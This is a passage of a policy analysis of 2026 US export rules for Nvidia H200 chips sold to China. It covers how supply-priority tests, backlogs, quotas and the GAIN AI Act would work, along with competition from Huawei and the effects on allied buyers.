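BIS may have reduced or delayed a license without disclosing it. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, and even members of Congress have struggled to get totals. In May, Senator Chris Coons, who had cosponsored the GAIN AI Act, wrote to Lutnick to ask how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had shipped, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). The number of applications isn't public, so nobody outside the government can tell how many failed.

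The available evidence suggests that the conditions had little effect. BIS approved licenses worth about $10 billion during a severe chip shortage. Nvidia presumably certified the chips it shipped, though the approvals alone don't prove this because certification can come later. The Center for a New American Security and McGuire had doubted that sellers could honestly meet the condition on delays during the shortage. Either BIS read the condition more loosely than they did, or the chips came from stock.

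The numbers are consistent with the second explanation. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in storage in late 2025. Subtracting the 120,000 or so it sold to China leaves 580,000, close to the 600,000 Reuters found in Hong Kong. The match may be a coincidence, because the figures come from different sources, Nvidia also sold H200s elsewhere, and Huang had announced new production in March. If most exports did come from old stock, they took very little supply from customers waiting for Blackwells.

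If Nvidia made many of the stranded H200s after the March restart, American buyers lost more than the figures for completed sales to China suggest. Every 100,000 of those chips would have used enough memory for 75,000 B200s, then sat in a warehouse where neither American nor Chinese companies could use them.

The 50 percent cap probably never limited sales. The licenses that BIS had approved by July covered less than half of the estimated 850,000 H200s, and Nvidia sold about a seventh of that number. The cap could have limited sales if Chinese officials had allowed more purchases, because 10 companies buying their full US allowance of 100,000 chips each would have exceeded it.

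Chinese companies also ordered a graphics card that the rule does not cover. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is more than 10 times the value of the licensed Hopper sales. The card is weak enough to comply with US export limits, so Nvidia would not have to certify anything about American supply before shipping it. The cards presumably still need wafers that other customers could use.

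### Forecasts, limits and actual sales

The policy's supporters and critics had both expected much larger sales. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would buy more than 2 million chips in a year without restrictions. Huang had estimated the Chinese market for competitive data center chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift. The 25 percent tariff on sales of $3.3 billion would raise about $0.8 billion, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had calculated a maximum of $6.75 billion.

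| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders reported around the time of the rule | More than 2 million |
| Estimated 50 percent cap for Nvidia | 850,000 |
| US licenses approved by mid-July 2026 | About 370,000, at $27,000 each |
| Chinese approvals expected in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales through October 25, 2026 | At most about 120,000 |

When two governments limit the same trade, the lower limit sets the most that companies can sell. If US rules allow 850,000 chips and Chinese officials allow 200,000, sales cannot exceed 200,000, and cutting the US cap to 400,000 would not change the sales figures. Low sales in 2026 are therefore poor evidence either that the supply conditions protected American buyers or that they were too strict for Nvidia to accept.

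The rule would have been properly tested only if Chinese officials had let companies buy freely while chips were still scarce. Nvidia would then have sold its stored H200s fairly quickly and needed memory to make more. It would have had to certify that the new chips would not delay any American order, at a time when it was telling investors it could not meet demand. BIS would have had to accept that certification or stop the sales.

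The episode suggests that a US rule alone cannot determine how much American technology China uses. A supply-priority rule limits how much China may buy, and the Chinese government can choose to let in less. Sacks had wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, but Chinese officials let in only a limited number of H200s for training, where they were hardest to replace, and tried to reserve inference for Chinese chipmakers.

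## Can anyone tell when domestic demand has been met?

People can tell only roughly when domestic demand has been met, and only after someone has fixed a price. Chinese limits kept H200 sales so low in 2026 that BIS never had to say in public whether American customers had all the chips they wanted. If sales had been larger, BIS would have needed an answer, and sellers and buyers can influence almost every figure it could use to find one.

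### How a price rise ends a backlog

Suppose chipmakers can supply 10 million chips in a year. At $30,000 each, American buyers want 12 million, so they are 2 million short. At $36,000, they want only 10 million. A 20 percent price rise therefore ends the backlog without any increase in production. The companies that dropped out would still like chips at the old price, but a count of unfilled orders would not include them.

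Now suppose that demand keeps falling at the same rate as the price rises, so that Americans want 9 million chips at $39,000. At that price, the seller can fill every American order and export 1 million chips. If Chinese buyers pay the same price, the seller takes in $390 billion, compared with $360 billion from selling all 10 million at home for $36,000. The seller has complied with the rule, and the chips have gone to the highest bidders, as they might have without the rule.

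A backlog test therefore protects Americans mainly when the seller charges less than buyers would pay and chooses who gets the chips. Nvidia's long backlog suggests that it was doing this in 2025 and 2026. It may have kept prices down because of long contracts, or to keep its largest customers loyal. A strict test would give it a new reason to charge them more.

The US texts treat price differently. Under the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal, an American buyer had to match the terms of the planned foreign sale. This makes "demand" definite, because officials need to know only whether any American would pay what the Chinese customer has agreed to pay. The Act's backlog clause is looser. Under H.R. 5885, a formal request counts if it states a quantity, a price and a delivery time, even if the seller rejects the price. Read literally, the clause would let a laboratory create a backlog by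 requesting B200s at half the going rate. BIS might have excluded such requests, since the bill also says they must follow "ordinary commercial practice". The supply conditions in the January 2026 rule do not mention price.

Duprey (2026), in *What Nvidia’s CFO Just Revealed About GPU Demand*, reports that rents rose in 2026 by 20 percent for the H100 and 15 percent for the older A100. Aging chips normally get cheaper, so these increases are good evidence of a shortage. But higher rents also hide some of the shortage, because a startup that gives up at the new rent does not appear in any backlog.

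### The data behind each test

| Test | Data it needs | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Order backlog | Unfilled American orders, without duplicates | The seller, server makers and buyers |
| Waiting time | Requested and actual delivery dates, and a normal wait for comparison | The seller and each buyer |
| Public offer with no takers | The terms of the foreign sale and any American responses | The seller, and BIS if it runs the portal |
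| Shipment ratio | Chips shipped for use in the United States and chips exported | The seller, and customs officials for exports |
| Official estimate | All of these, plus factory capacity and buyers' plans | Companies in several countries |

### Orders that nobody means to keep

Buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose again that supply is 10 million chips and real demand is 12 million, and that the seller fills the same share of every order. A company that needs 1,000 chips and orders 1,000 gets 833. If it orders 1,200 while the others order only what they need, it gets about 1,000. But if every company inflates its order by 20 percent, total orders rise to 14.4 million and the company gets 833 again. The apparent shortage has grown from 2 million chips to 4.4 million, although real demand is still 12 million.

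*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) calls this shortage gaming and gives several cases from electronics. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and managers could not tell how many were real. Many resellers canceled once the rationing ended, and the excess stock and capacity cost the company millions of dollars. When customers feared shortages of memory chips in the 1980s, they placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from the first to deliver and canceled the rest.

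An AI company could do the same by asking two server makers for the same 1,000 GPUs. If both pass the order on, Nvidia sees demand for 2,000. Published totals don't help find the duplicates. The consulting firm Deloitte counts more than $122 billion of AI business at five server makers, but that figure combines orders, backlogs and "pipelines", which can include sales no customer has agreed to yet.

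Bray and colleagues measured the effect in *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, using 1,370 days of records from 73 grocery stores in China. When the warehouse ran low, the stores rushed to stock up, which raised the study's measures of how much orders swing relative to sales by 6 to 19 percent. The figure may not carry over to AI chips, because a laboratory has more to lose from a shortage than a grocer does but also pays far more for stock it does not need. Tunguz, an investor, expects a similar overreaction in the physical equipment for AI, where some suppliers are sold out years ahead.

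Inflated orders are unlikely to explain the whole chip shortage. Renters pay for computing time, so rental prices would probably not have risen this much if most of the demand had been fake. Inflated orders mainly make the size of the backlog uncertain, which is a problem for a rule under which one unfilled order can stop an export.

Sellers can also make domestic demand look lower than it is. A chipmaker that wants an export license could tell American customers to hold their orders until next year, and its order book would then show no backlog. H.R. 5885 guards against this by counting formal requests as well as accepted orders. The January 2026 rule refers only to "existing or new orders", so its protection against this tactic depends largely on whether BIS counts requests that the seller has not accepted.

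### How long is too long to wait?

A seller that quotes a 12-month lead time and meets it is never late. ARI wrote in its letter to the Senate that in late 2024 Nvidia's Blackwell production was booked about 12 months ahead. If BIS had accepted that as the normal lead time, it would have found few delays, while a three-month standard would probably have shown widespread delays. A seller could also quote longer lead times shortly before applying for a license.

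Brookings raises the opposite worry, that a company with cautious delivery estimates could clash with regulators who have a stricter idea of what is standard. Both problems come from leaving the term undefined. BIS could start with the time needed to make and test a chip, add a fixed allowance for ordinary scheduling, and treat anything longer as delay. This would work better than relying on past waits, since a new product such as Vera Rubin has none from a period without a shortage.

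Officials would also need to know when the buyer could use the chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power in recent years, not processors as such, according to Brookings. If a data center opens in June, a delivery in May is not late, even if the company ordered the chips the previous spring. But buyers have little reason to admit they can wait. A company could name a January date to secure its place in line and then store the chips until June.

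### Offers, and bids meant to block a rival

A public offer is the most direct way to find out whether Americans want particular chips at a particular price. If nobody responds to a notice offering 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the seller has better evidence of demand at that price than any forecast.

The seller still controls the offer, and it could agree with the Chinese customer on a price of $35,000, then return $8,000 of that through free networking equipment or engineering help. American buyers would see only the $35,000 price. The GAIN AI Act's ban on better terms for foreigners covers this in principle, but an auditor would have to find the side deal.

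An American company could also ask for the chips to keep them from a competitor. The GAIN AI Act called for rules on bad faith, which could have caught a company that repeatedly asked for chips and never paid for them.

They would have been less useful against one that did pay. Suppose an American cloud company competes with the Chinese customer in Southeast Asia. It could buy the 10,000 chips for $270 million and rent them out. Blocking its rival would then cost only what it lost on the chips, or nothing if it made a profit. Officials could hardly call this bad faith, because the company wanted the chips and used them.

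Nvidia told investors in May 2026 that the Act could "allow private U.S. persons to review and overturn licensing and foreign policy decisions." This overstates the buyers' power, because they would have had to make their claim before BIS ruled on the license and then pay for the chips. But Nvidia was right that a private company could have stopped a sale the administration wanted.

### Shipment ratios and official estimates

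A ratio, such as the January rule's 50 percent cap, requires only two totals. It is the hardest test to manipulate, because a seller has to deliver two chips in the United States for every additional one it sends to China. But the seller could still raise its U.S. total by placing chips with American companies whose risk it has agreed to carry. According to Hudson Labs, which summarizes Nvidia's financial reports, Nvidia must buy any computing capacity that some AI cloud companies have committed to provide but cannot sell to anyone else. Chips bought under such a guarantee could count toward the U.S. total even if few outside customers wanted them. There is no sign that Nvidia made these deals to raise its cap, but an auditor would want to look at them.

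The ratio is also the test that reveals least about demand, since it leaves out unfilled orders.

An official estimate could take everything into account. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to certify that a license will not harm the availability to US persons of advanced chips or of major components such as high-bandwidth memory. Including memory would close a gap in the January rule. The department would also have to send its analysis to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving the license, and the committees could question the figures.

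Officials would first have to get the figures from the companies that hold them. Memory makers in South Korea know their production plans, TSMC knows who has booked its wafers, and American cloud companies know how many chips they can install. Much of this is in private contracts, and Nvidia's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade, as Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Outside researchers have to fill the gaps with assumptions. For example, Epoch AI estimates who owns AMD's chips mainly by taking estimates for 2024, which attribute most sales to Meta and Microsoft, and extending them to 2025.

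The estimate would also depend on what officials mean by demand. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that the country had "more than enough chips" to carry out its plans for the next two years or so, according to CSIS. Four months later, Jensen Huang said in an Nvidia press release (2025) that "cloud GPUs are sold out". Both statements could be true, because Kratsios compared supply with the government's goals, while Huang compared it with what customers wanted to rent. An administration could use the first measure to justify exports or the second to oppose them.

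The effect officials have to find may also be smaller than the error in their forecast. Kerravala reports that in November 2026 Nvidia raised its growth outlook for the next fiscal year from 70 to 75 percent. Its licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2 percent of data center revenue in their best quarter. An official could defend almost any conclusion about an export of that size by choosing a slightly different forecast.

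### Between a ban and a formality

A rule that bars exports while any American buyer is waiting for chips is nearly impossible to meet if read strictly. Four large technology companies alone plan to spend up to $730 billion in 2026, according to Deloitte, and they would probably take more chips if they could get them. Even in a calm market, a seller that fills 99.9 percent of 10,000 American orders on time has 10 late ones. Since a single late order would fail the test, the rule would in effect ban exports.

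Nvidia claimed there was no shortage. ARI replied that, in that case, the GAIN AI Act would cost the company nothing, because it could fill its American orders and then sell to China. This is a good reply to Nvidia but a weaker defense of the strictest wording, since a few orders will be late even when chips are plentiful.

If the condition is read loosely, it changes little, because the seller picks the normal lead time, decides which requests count as orders and certifies the result. The January rule lets BIS demand supporting data and requires testing by an independent laboratory, but the laboratory tests only what the chips can do, not whether Americans are short of them.

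BIS could set a standard between the two and permit exports once a seller has delivered, say, 95 percent of its American orders, measured in TPP, within a month of the agreed date. A general shortage would then block a sale, but a few late orders would not. Someone would have to choose the percentage, though, and so decide openly how many Americans may wait while chips go to China. A rule against "any delay" leaves that decision to whoever reviews the license.

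### Would deposits, audits, penalties or quotas help?

Deposits would deter many false orders. With a nonrefundable deposit of 20 percent, a company that padded its order by 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would risk $6 million. A rival that ordered 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each to block their sale would risk $54 million. Deposits would not stop a rival that completes the purchase, and they are hardest on buyers with little cash. A university that wanted 500 H200s would need $2.7 million upfront.

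Auditors could compare orders across server makers, look for cancellations and check whether buyers had installed earlier deliveries. Companies already share some of this information for their own purposes. Lee and colleagues describe how IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple required resellers to report how much stock they had resold, because orders alone were a poor guide to demand. BIS could make similar reporting a license condition, though it would need help from TSMC and the memory makers to check for diverted factory capacity.

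Penalties work best against false statements about facts, such as the number of chips shipped. H.R. 5885 directed BIS to set penalties for misrepresenting or concealing material facts. Forecasts are harder to punish fairly. Brookings warns that an unexpected shortage can look obvious afterward, so officials might accuse a company that made an honest mistake. Heavy penalties attached to vague terms could also deter careful companies and leave the trade to those more willing to take risks. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns of "certification risk" and expects applications from exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply."

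With a fixed quota, officials don't have to measure domestic demand. If the government allowed 200,000 H200s a year to go to China, officials would only have to count the chips exported. But unless they kept revising the quota, it would allow exports during a shortage and hold back chips that domestic buyers didn't want during a surplus.

The most workable design is probably a quota combined with a public offer. The quota would limit the harm if the seller's claims about supply were wrong. The offer, with deposits from those who respond, would show whether any American buyer wanted these chips at the foreign price. Officials would still need production data for new chips, because the offer would not show whether making them had delayed Blackwell production.

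### Would startups and universities get more chips?

ARI's letter argues that backlogs push smaller American buyers to the back of the queue. A supply-priority rule would move them ahead of Chinese customers but not ahead of the large American companies at the front.

A seller would often have good reason to serve those companies first. Four direct customers owed 65 percent of the money that Nvidia was due from its customers in October 2025, according to figures in a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Some of these may be server makers that supply many smaller buyers, but Nvidia clearly depends on a few large accounts. Large buyers could also buy all the chips that a rule made available at home. All the licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China through October 2026 cost at most about $3.3 billion, less than half a percent of the $730 billion that the four technology companies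 plan to spend in a year.

Small buyers would have a better chance of getting older chips. Large cloud companies have mostly stopped buying Hopper chips such as the H200, so a university that can make good use of H200s might face little competition for them under a right of first refusal. For many universities, the budget is a bigger obstacle than waiting for chips, because they would still have to pay the Chinese customer's price, about $216,000 for the eight chips in a typical server, and then buy the rest of the server.

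Most startups rent chips rather than buy them, so they would benefit only indirectly, if at all. If American cloud companies had bought and rented out all of the roughly 120,000 H200s that went to Chinese customers, rents would probably have fallen only slightly, because those chips were less than 3 percent of the estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips sold worldwide. The cloud companies might also have kept some of the chips for their own models.

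A rule meant to help small buyers would have to reserve chips for them, for instance by setting aside a tenth of each public offer for orders below 1,000 chips. It would also have to ban quick resale, because otherwise a large company could buy the reserved chips through a small one.

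## Would supply-priority rules weaken US chipmakers and strain allies?

A supply-priority rule would probably cost US chipmakers little as long as American customers are willing to buy every chip they can make. The bigger risk is that foreign customers will have moved to Huawei by the time chips are plentiful again. In 2026, the Chinese government was already pushing customers there to switch. The US proposals and rules mostly don't restrict sales to allies, but they also don't give German or Japanese customers any priority when chips are scarce.

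### How the rules could help Huawei

Critics of the GAIN AI Act expected that Chinese companies at risk of losing their chips to American buyers at the last moment would offer less money or go to another supplier. American chipmakers would then earn less and cut their research. Huawei would gain the customers, whose programmers would learn to write for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, making those customers harder to win back.

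Brookings argues that a right of first refusal puts a third party into every negotiation, and that the public notices would give foreign chipmakers information they could use against their American competitors. Thomas Howell, writing for CSIS, expects the Act to reduce chipmakers' access to foreign revenue, capital and research partners, and so to slow innovation over the long run. He also cites an earlier CSIS warning about "designing out", in which China develops products that contain no US technology and that US controls therefore don't cover.

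Nvidia claims that its foreign sales do not deprive Americans of anything and "expand the market for many U.S. businesses and industries," in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025).

### Bargaining for chips that someone else can claim

Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, and spends $5 million on lawyers, engineers and data center space before the deal is final. If there is an even chance each time that American buyers will claim all the chips, the company will need two attempts, on average, to complete one purchase. The failed attempts add an average of $5 million, or $500 a chip, which is less than 2 percent of the price. A buyer might ask for a discount of that size, but it would not seriously hurt Nvidia.

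Uncertainty about delivery is a bigger problem when the buyer needs a certain number of chips by a certain date. A company that planned to train a model on 10,000 chips may have little use for 4,000 of them. It would have good reason to place a second order with Huawei as insurance, and its engineers would then start adapting their software to Huawei's chips even if the H200s did arrive. This is a more plausible way for US chipmakers to lose customers than haggling over price.

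No right of first refusal for AI chips has taken effect in the United States, so there is no record of how buyers respond to one. The H200 trade offers some indirect evidence that buyers who fear losing a deal don't seem to bargain harder when they have no equally good alternative. Chinese companies knew in 2026 that either the US or Chinese government could stop a purchase, and they still ordered more than 2 million chips. By October, sellers in mainland China were asking roughly three times the previous year's price for H200 servers.

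Brookings also expects public notices to push down the price of American chips, but that depends on what the notices contain. S. 3150, the Senate bill that Brookings analyzes most closely, lets sellers leave out prices, customers' names and contract terms. The objection applies more to H.R. 5885, which lets BIS decide what the notices contain.

The Act's ban on better terms for foreigners could have raised prices for Chinese buyers. Suppose a chipmaker sells 100,000 chips a year to Americans at $30,000 each, and a Chinese company asks for 10,000 at $27,000. The discount would cost the chipmaker $30 million. If it had to offer Americans the same price, it would lose another $300 million, so it would probably refuse.

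The rule also covers AMD's chips, so a Chinese buyer can't avoid it by going to AMD. The main suppliers outside the United States are Chinese, so the argument depends on how good their chips are and how many they can make.

### Does revenue fall when Americans will buy every chip?

While memory is scarce, a chipmaker that loses a Chinese order for new H200s can use the same memory for B200s. Assume that Nvidia bears the full cost of the government's 25 percent share:

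$27,000 × 75% = $20,250 per H200

100,000 H200s × $20,250 ≈ $2.03 billion

$2.03 billion ÷ 75,000 B200s = $27,000 per B200

Nvidia therefore takes in more money from the B200s if they sell for more than $27,000 each. They almost certainly do, because a B200 has 2.27 times the computing power of an H200, and even the largest customers were paying $17,000 to $19,000 for an H200. This comparison leaves out the higher cost of making a B200, but it is consistent with Colette Kress's remark that H200 sales to China lowered Nvidia's profit margin.

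Stored chips are different, because Nvidia would lose about $14 billion in sales if a rule kept it from exporting its 700,000 stored H200s and no American buyer wanted them. This one-time loss would equal roughly 13 percent of its data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The last version of the GAIN AI Act might have caused this loss, but the January 2026 rule mostly avoids it.

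Neither loss seems likely to have forced Nvidia to cut research. In the two quarters when Nvidia made licensed sales to China, they made up less than 2 percent of its data center revenue, and the company expected to keep growing without them.

Chinese orders might also help persuade suppliers to build more factories, but that would matter more if American demand were too weak to justify the investment. In late 2026 Nvidia was greatly increasing its commitments to suppliers while forecasting no data center processor sales to China.

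Another of Howell's complaints about innovation is that export controls have made American companies design weaker chips for foreign customers. This fairly describes the H20, but that chip was a response to performance limits, and a supply-priority rule doesn't require anyone to make a weaker chip.

The argument about chipmakers' income would be strongest after the shortage, when American orders no longer fill the factories. But the rule would then allow a chipmaker to sell to China, because it would have chips left over. It would struggle instead to find Chinese customers who still wanted them.

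### Did Chinese buyers have an alternative?

The market research firm IDC counted the AI chips shipped to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026. The shares below come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The numbers for the smaller companies are rough estimates based on a total of about 2 million chips, which IDC's shipment figures for Nvidia and Huawei imply.

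| Supplier | Share | Chips shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 28% | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 5% | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 3% | about 60,000 |

Nvidia must have shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025, since its shipments a year later were down 44 percent. Huawei shipped just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025, about a quarter as many. A Chinese company that lost an Nvidia order in early 2025 could therefore turn to Huawei, but Huawei could not have supplied the whole market. Over the next year, Nvidia's half-yearly shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced at most about half of the loss.

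Other estimates are less favorable to Nvidia. The brokerage firm Bernstein put Nvidia and Huawei at about 40 percent each for 2025 and predicted about 8 percent for Nvidia and 50 percent for Huawei in 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The forecast for Nvidia seems too low, at least for the first half of the year, given IDC's count. In the fall, Huawei's Eric Xu said its Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, 2026). Huawei may have moved ahead after June, when IDC's count ends.

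It is also unclear what Nvidia's 678,000 chips were. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not list the products or say whether the total included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Licensed H200s can only have been a small part of the total, since Nvidia's sales of them through July came to less than $0.89 billion, or at most 33,000 chips at $27,000 each. The rest may have been weaker chips that need no license, older stock or smuggled goods. IDC's figures therefore show who was supplying China in 2026 but are little help in judging the January rule.

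Counting chips also makes Chinese suppliers look stronger than they are. CNAS forecast that China's factories would produce less computing power in 2026 than about 445,000 H200s provide. If Huawei ships as many chips in the second half of the year as in the first, it alone will have shipped more than 1.1 million. In that case, either its average chip has less than 40 percent of an H200's computing power, or the forecast was too low.

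Huawei's best chips, the Ascend 950 series, are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures, industry analysts told the Associated Press in an article carried by ABC News. Chinese suppliers held more than half of their home market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to the headline findings of *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

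By late 2026, a Chinese company had a real alternative for inference and a weaker one for training large models. But Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China, a research company, said in June that demand for chips in China exceeded supply, and the high resale prices in October suggest that it still did. Howell's prediction that Chinese chipmakers would soon compete with American ones around the world may still come true, but chipmakers that can't fill their orders at home have few chips to export to countries such as Brazil.

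### Would Beijing have favored Huawei anyway?

China's government discouraged purchases of the H20 before any supply-priority rule existed. In 2026, its own limits, rather than those in the January rule, were probably the main constraint on H200 sales. Since it already keeps out chips that Chinese companies want, it is unlikely to let them depend on Nvidia just because delivery has become more certain.

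Critics of export controls can reply that US restrictions gave China its reason to seek self-sufficiency. ABC News reports that Chinese chipmakers rushed to become self-sufficient after the United States cut off Huawei in 2019 and later restricted China as a whole. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, and he has often complained that US policy hands a $50 billion market to Huawei. On this view, a rule that puts Chinese customers last would confirm Beijing's belief that American suppliers are unreliable.

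The reply is a reasonable account of the past, but looser rules would not necessarily win the market back now. He Hui of the research firm Omdia said that China "now believes in its own self-sufficiency and supply capabilities." The US made a large concession when it approved the H200, and China's government responded by rationing the chip. A supply condition would probably have changed Nvidia's share much less than the rationing did.

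The loss of customers would matter more in countries that let companies choose their own suppliers. David Sacks has said he judges export controls by whether American technology ends up dominating the world, and he worries that developing countries could be running on Huawei's systems in five years. The later GAIN AI bills would have affected few customers in those countries, so his worry applies better to the September 2025 draft, which would have required licenses for sales nearly worldwide.

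### What happens to allied buyers?

The January 2026 rule lets a chipmaker fill Chinese orders while German customers wait, as long as no American order is late. German customers can also lose out when American demand is high. Suppose a chipmaker has 10,000 chips and American customers order all of them. It may still send 3,000 to Germany, because neither the January rule nor the GAIN AI Act requires it to serve Americans before Germans. But 3,000 American orders would then be unfilled, which could stop its exports to China under the Act's backlog test. A company that wants Chinese business therefore has a reason to serve its American customers before its German ones.

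The 50 percent cap has a similar effect, because every two H200s Nvidia delivers in the US allow it to send one more to China, while deliveries to Europe don't raise the limit. The effect is probably small for now, since it would make little sense for Nvidia to annoy large European customers for the sake of its small sales to China.

Allies can also gain, because a seller that cannot ship to China can offer the chips to anyone else. If those chips were distributed as AI computing power is now, about a quarter would go to other countries, though not all to allies.

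#### Equal priority for allies

Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for giving allied or "Western" buyers equal priority. Such a rule would have to specify which countries count, who gets the chips when American and allied buyers together want more than are available, and how BIS would check orders in other countries.

A strict backlog test, under which one overdue order in the United States can stop an export, would be even harder to pass if it covered allied buyers, because an overdue order in any of 30 countries could also stop one. BIS could more easily add allied buyers to a ratio. By CNAS's estimates, counting every foreign sale of the H200 as a sale to an ally would raise the cap for China only from 850,000 chips to 1 million. Including allied sales in the ratio would reward Nvidia for supplying allies but also let more chips go to China.

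#### Could allies retaliate?

Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) considers how allies might respond if the United States tried to keep nearly all advanced AI chips for itself. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, might refuse to tighten their controls on China. In the worst case, they might loosen those controls, which would help Chinese chipmakers catch up. Allies might also hold up joint research. American companies would suffer too, because they need electricity in countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway for some of their data centers.

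These warnings concern a worldwide restriction, and allies would have much less to complain about if a rule covered only sales to China. If Congress gave American buyers priority over all foreign buyers, Washington would be telling its partners to wait for chips that their own factories helped produce. South Korean companies make much of the scarce memory, and TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan.

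### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The Biden administration had already tried to control how AI chips were distributed around the world, though without putting American orders first. Its AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power companies could build in most other countries, with the aim of keeping the largest data centers in the United States and a few close allies. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, officials also wanted fewer surplus chips in circulation that might end up in China, because they could not watch every data center.

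For the large group of countries between the 18 exempt partners and those under an arms embargo, the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists these allowances:

- Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs needed no license and did not count against a country's cap.
- Buyers without trusted status could together get up to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country.
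- A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double that cap to 100,000.
- A company that met strict security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years.

American cloud companies could get a broader trusted status if they kept at least half of their installed computing power in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes this condition as an obligation on the largest of these companies. Companies with the status could place no more than 25 percent of their chips in the middle group of countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries, such as India.

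Several friendly countries resented being placed in the middle group. The Carnegie Endowment lists Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe among those left out of the top group. Rhodium Group points out that the rule also divided the EU's internal market, because only some member states were in the top group. Carnegie wanted to keep the basic structure but add the whole EU and several other partners to the top group, drop the 7 percent limit, and give India a higher cap.

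The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). BIS said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. BIS did not remove most of the rule from the regulations until November 19, 2026.

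#### Was the GAIN AI Act a revival?

Howell and Nvidia both said that supply-priority rules would weaken US chipmakers and strain allies. Howell's comparison relies partly on the claim that the Diffusion Rule made chip companies keep half of their production for domestic users. Rhodium Group and Carnegie Endowment instead describe the ratio as a limit on where cloud companies could install their chips. Under that limit, Nvidia could have sold most of its output to foreign companies in the 18 favored countries.

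The September 2025 draft bore the closest resemblance because it required licenses for most of the world. The later bills dropped that requirement but borrowed the 50 percent ratio to define their exemption for trusted American companies. The January 2026 rule uses the same percentage for another purpose.

| | What the 50 percent limits | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | At least half of a company's computing power must be in the United States | American cloud companies with trusted status |
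| Later GAIN AI bills | The same | American companies that want the exemption |
| January 2026 rule | Exports of a chip to China may be at most half of its US shipments | Chipmakers selling to China |

The GAIN AI Act's central idea, giving American buyers first refusal, was new. The Diffusion Rule gave an American startup no claim on a chip that Nvidia had agreed to sell abroad. It is therefore fair to call the Act a revival of that rule when describing the worldwide licenses in its first draft, and partly fair when describing the later exemption, but misleading when describing how the Act would have treated Chinese orders.

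### Chips in exchange for investment

In early 2026 the Trump administration considered a worldwide rule of its own. On March 5, Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft that would have applied to allies as well as other countries, with conditions that grew stricter as the number of chips rose:

- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a larger cluster.
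- A company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from its government to the United States.
- Installations of up to 200,000 could also involve visits by US export control officials.
- For 200,000 or more, the United States might require the foreign country to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees.

The Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalize the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress said the draft could reduce smuggling, but that its license requirements were too broad and raised concerns that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies.

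The draft would have let an ally get more chips by investing in US data centers, whereas a supply-priority rule makes foreign buyers wait for what is left after domestic demand is met. The draft might also have lengthened the wait for everyone, because during a shortage the investment would increase demand for chips faster than supply. For example, if Japan had to help pay for a data center in Ohio before it could import 200,000 chips, the Ohio data center would need chips too.

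Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the department withdrew the draft on March 13, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, and gave no reason. A former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration. A current official told Freifeld that the rule "was always a draft" and all the reported discussions were preliminary.

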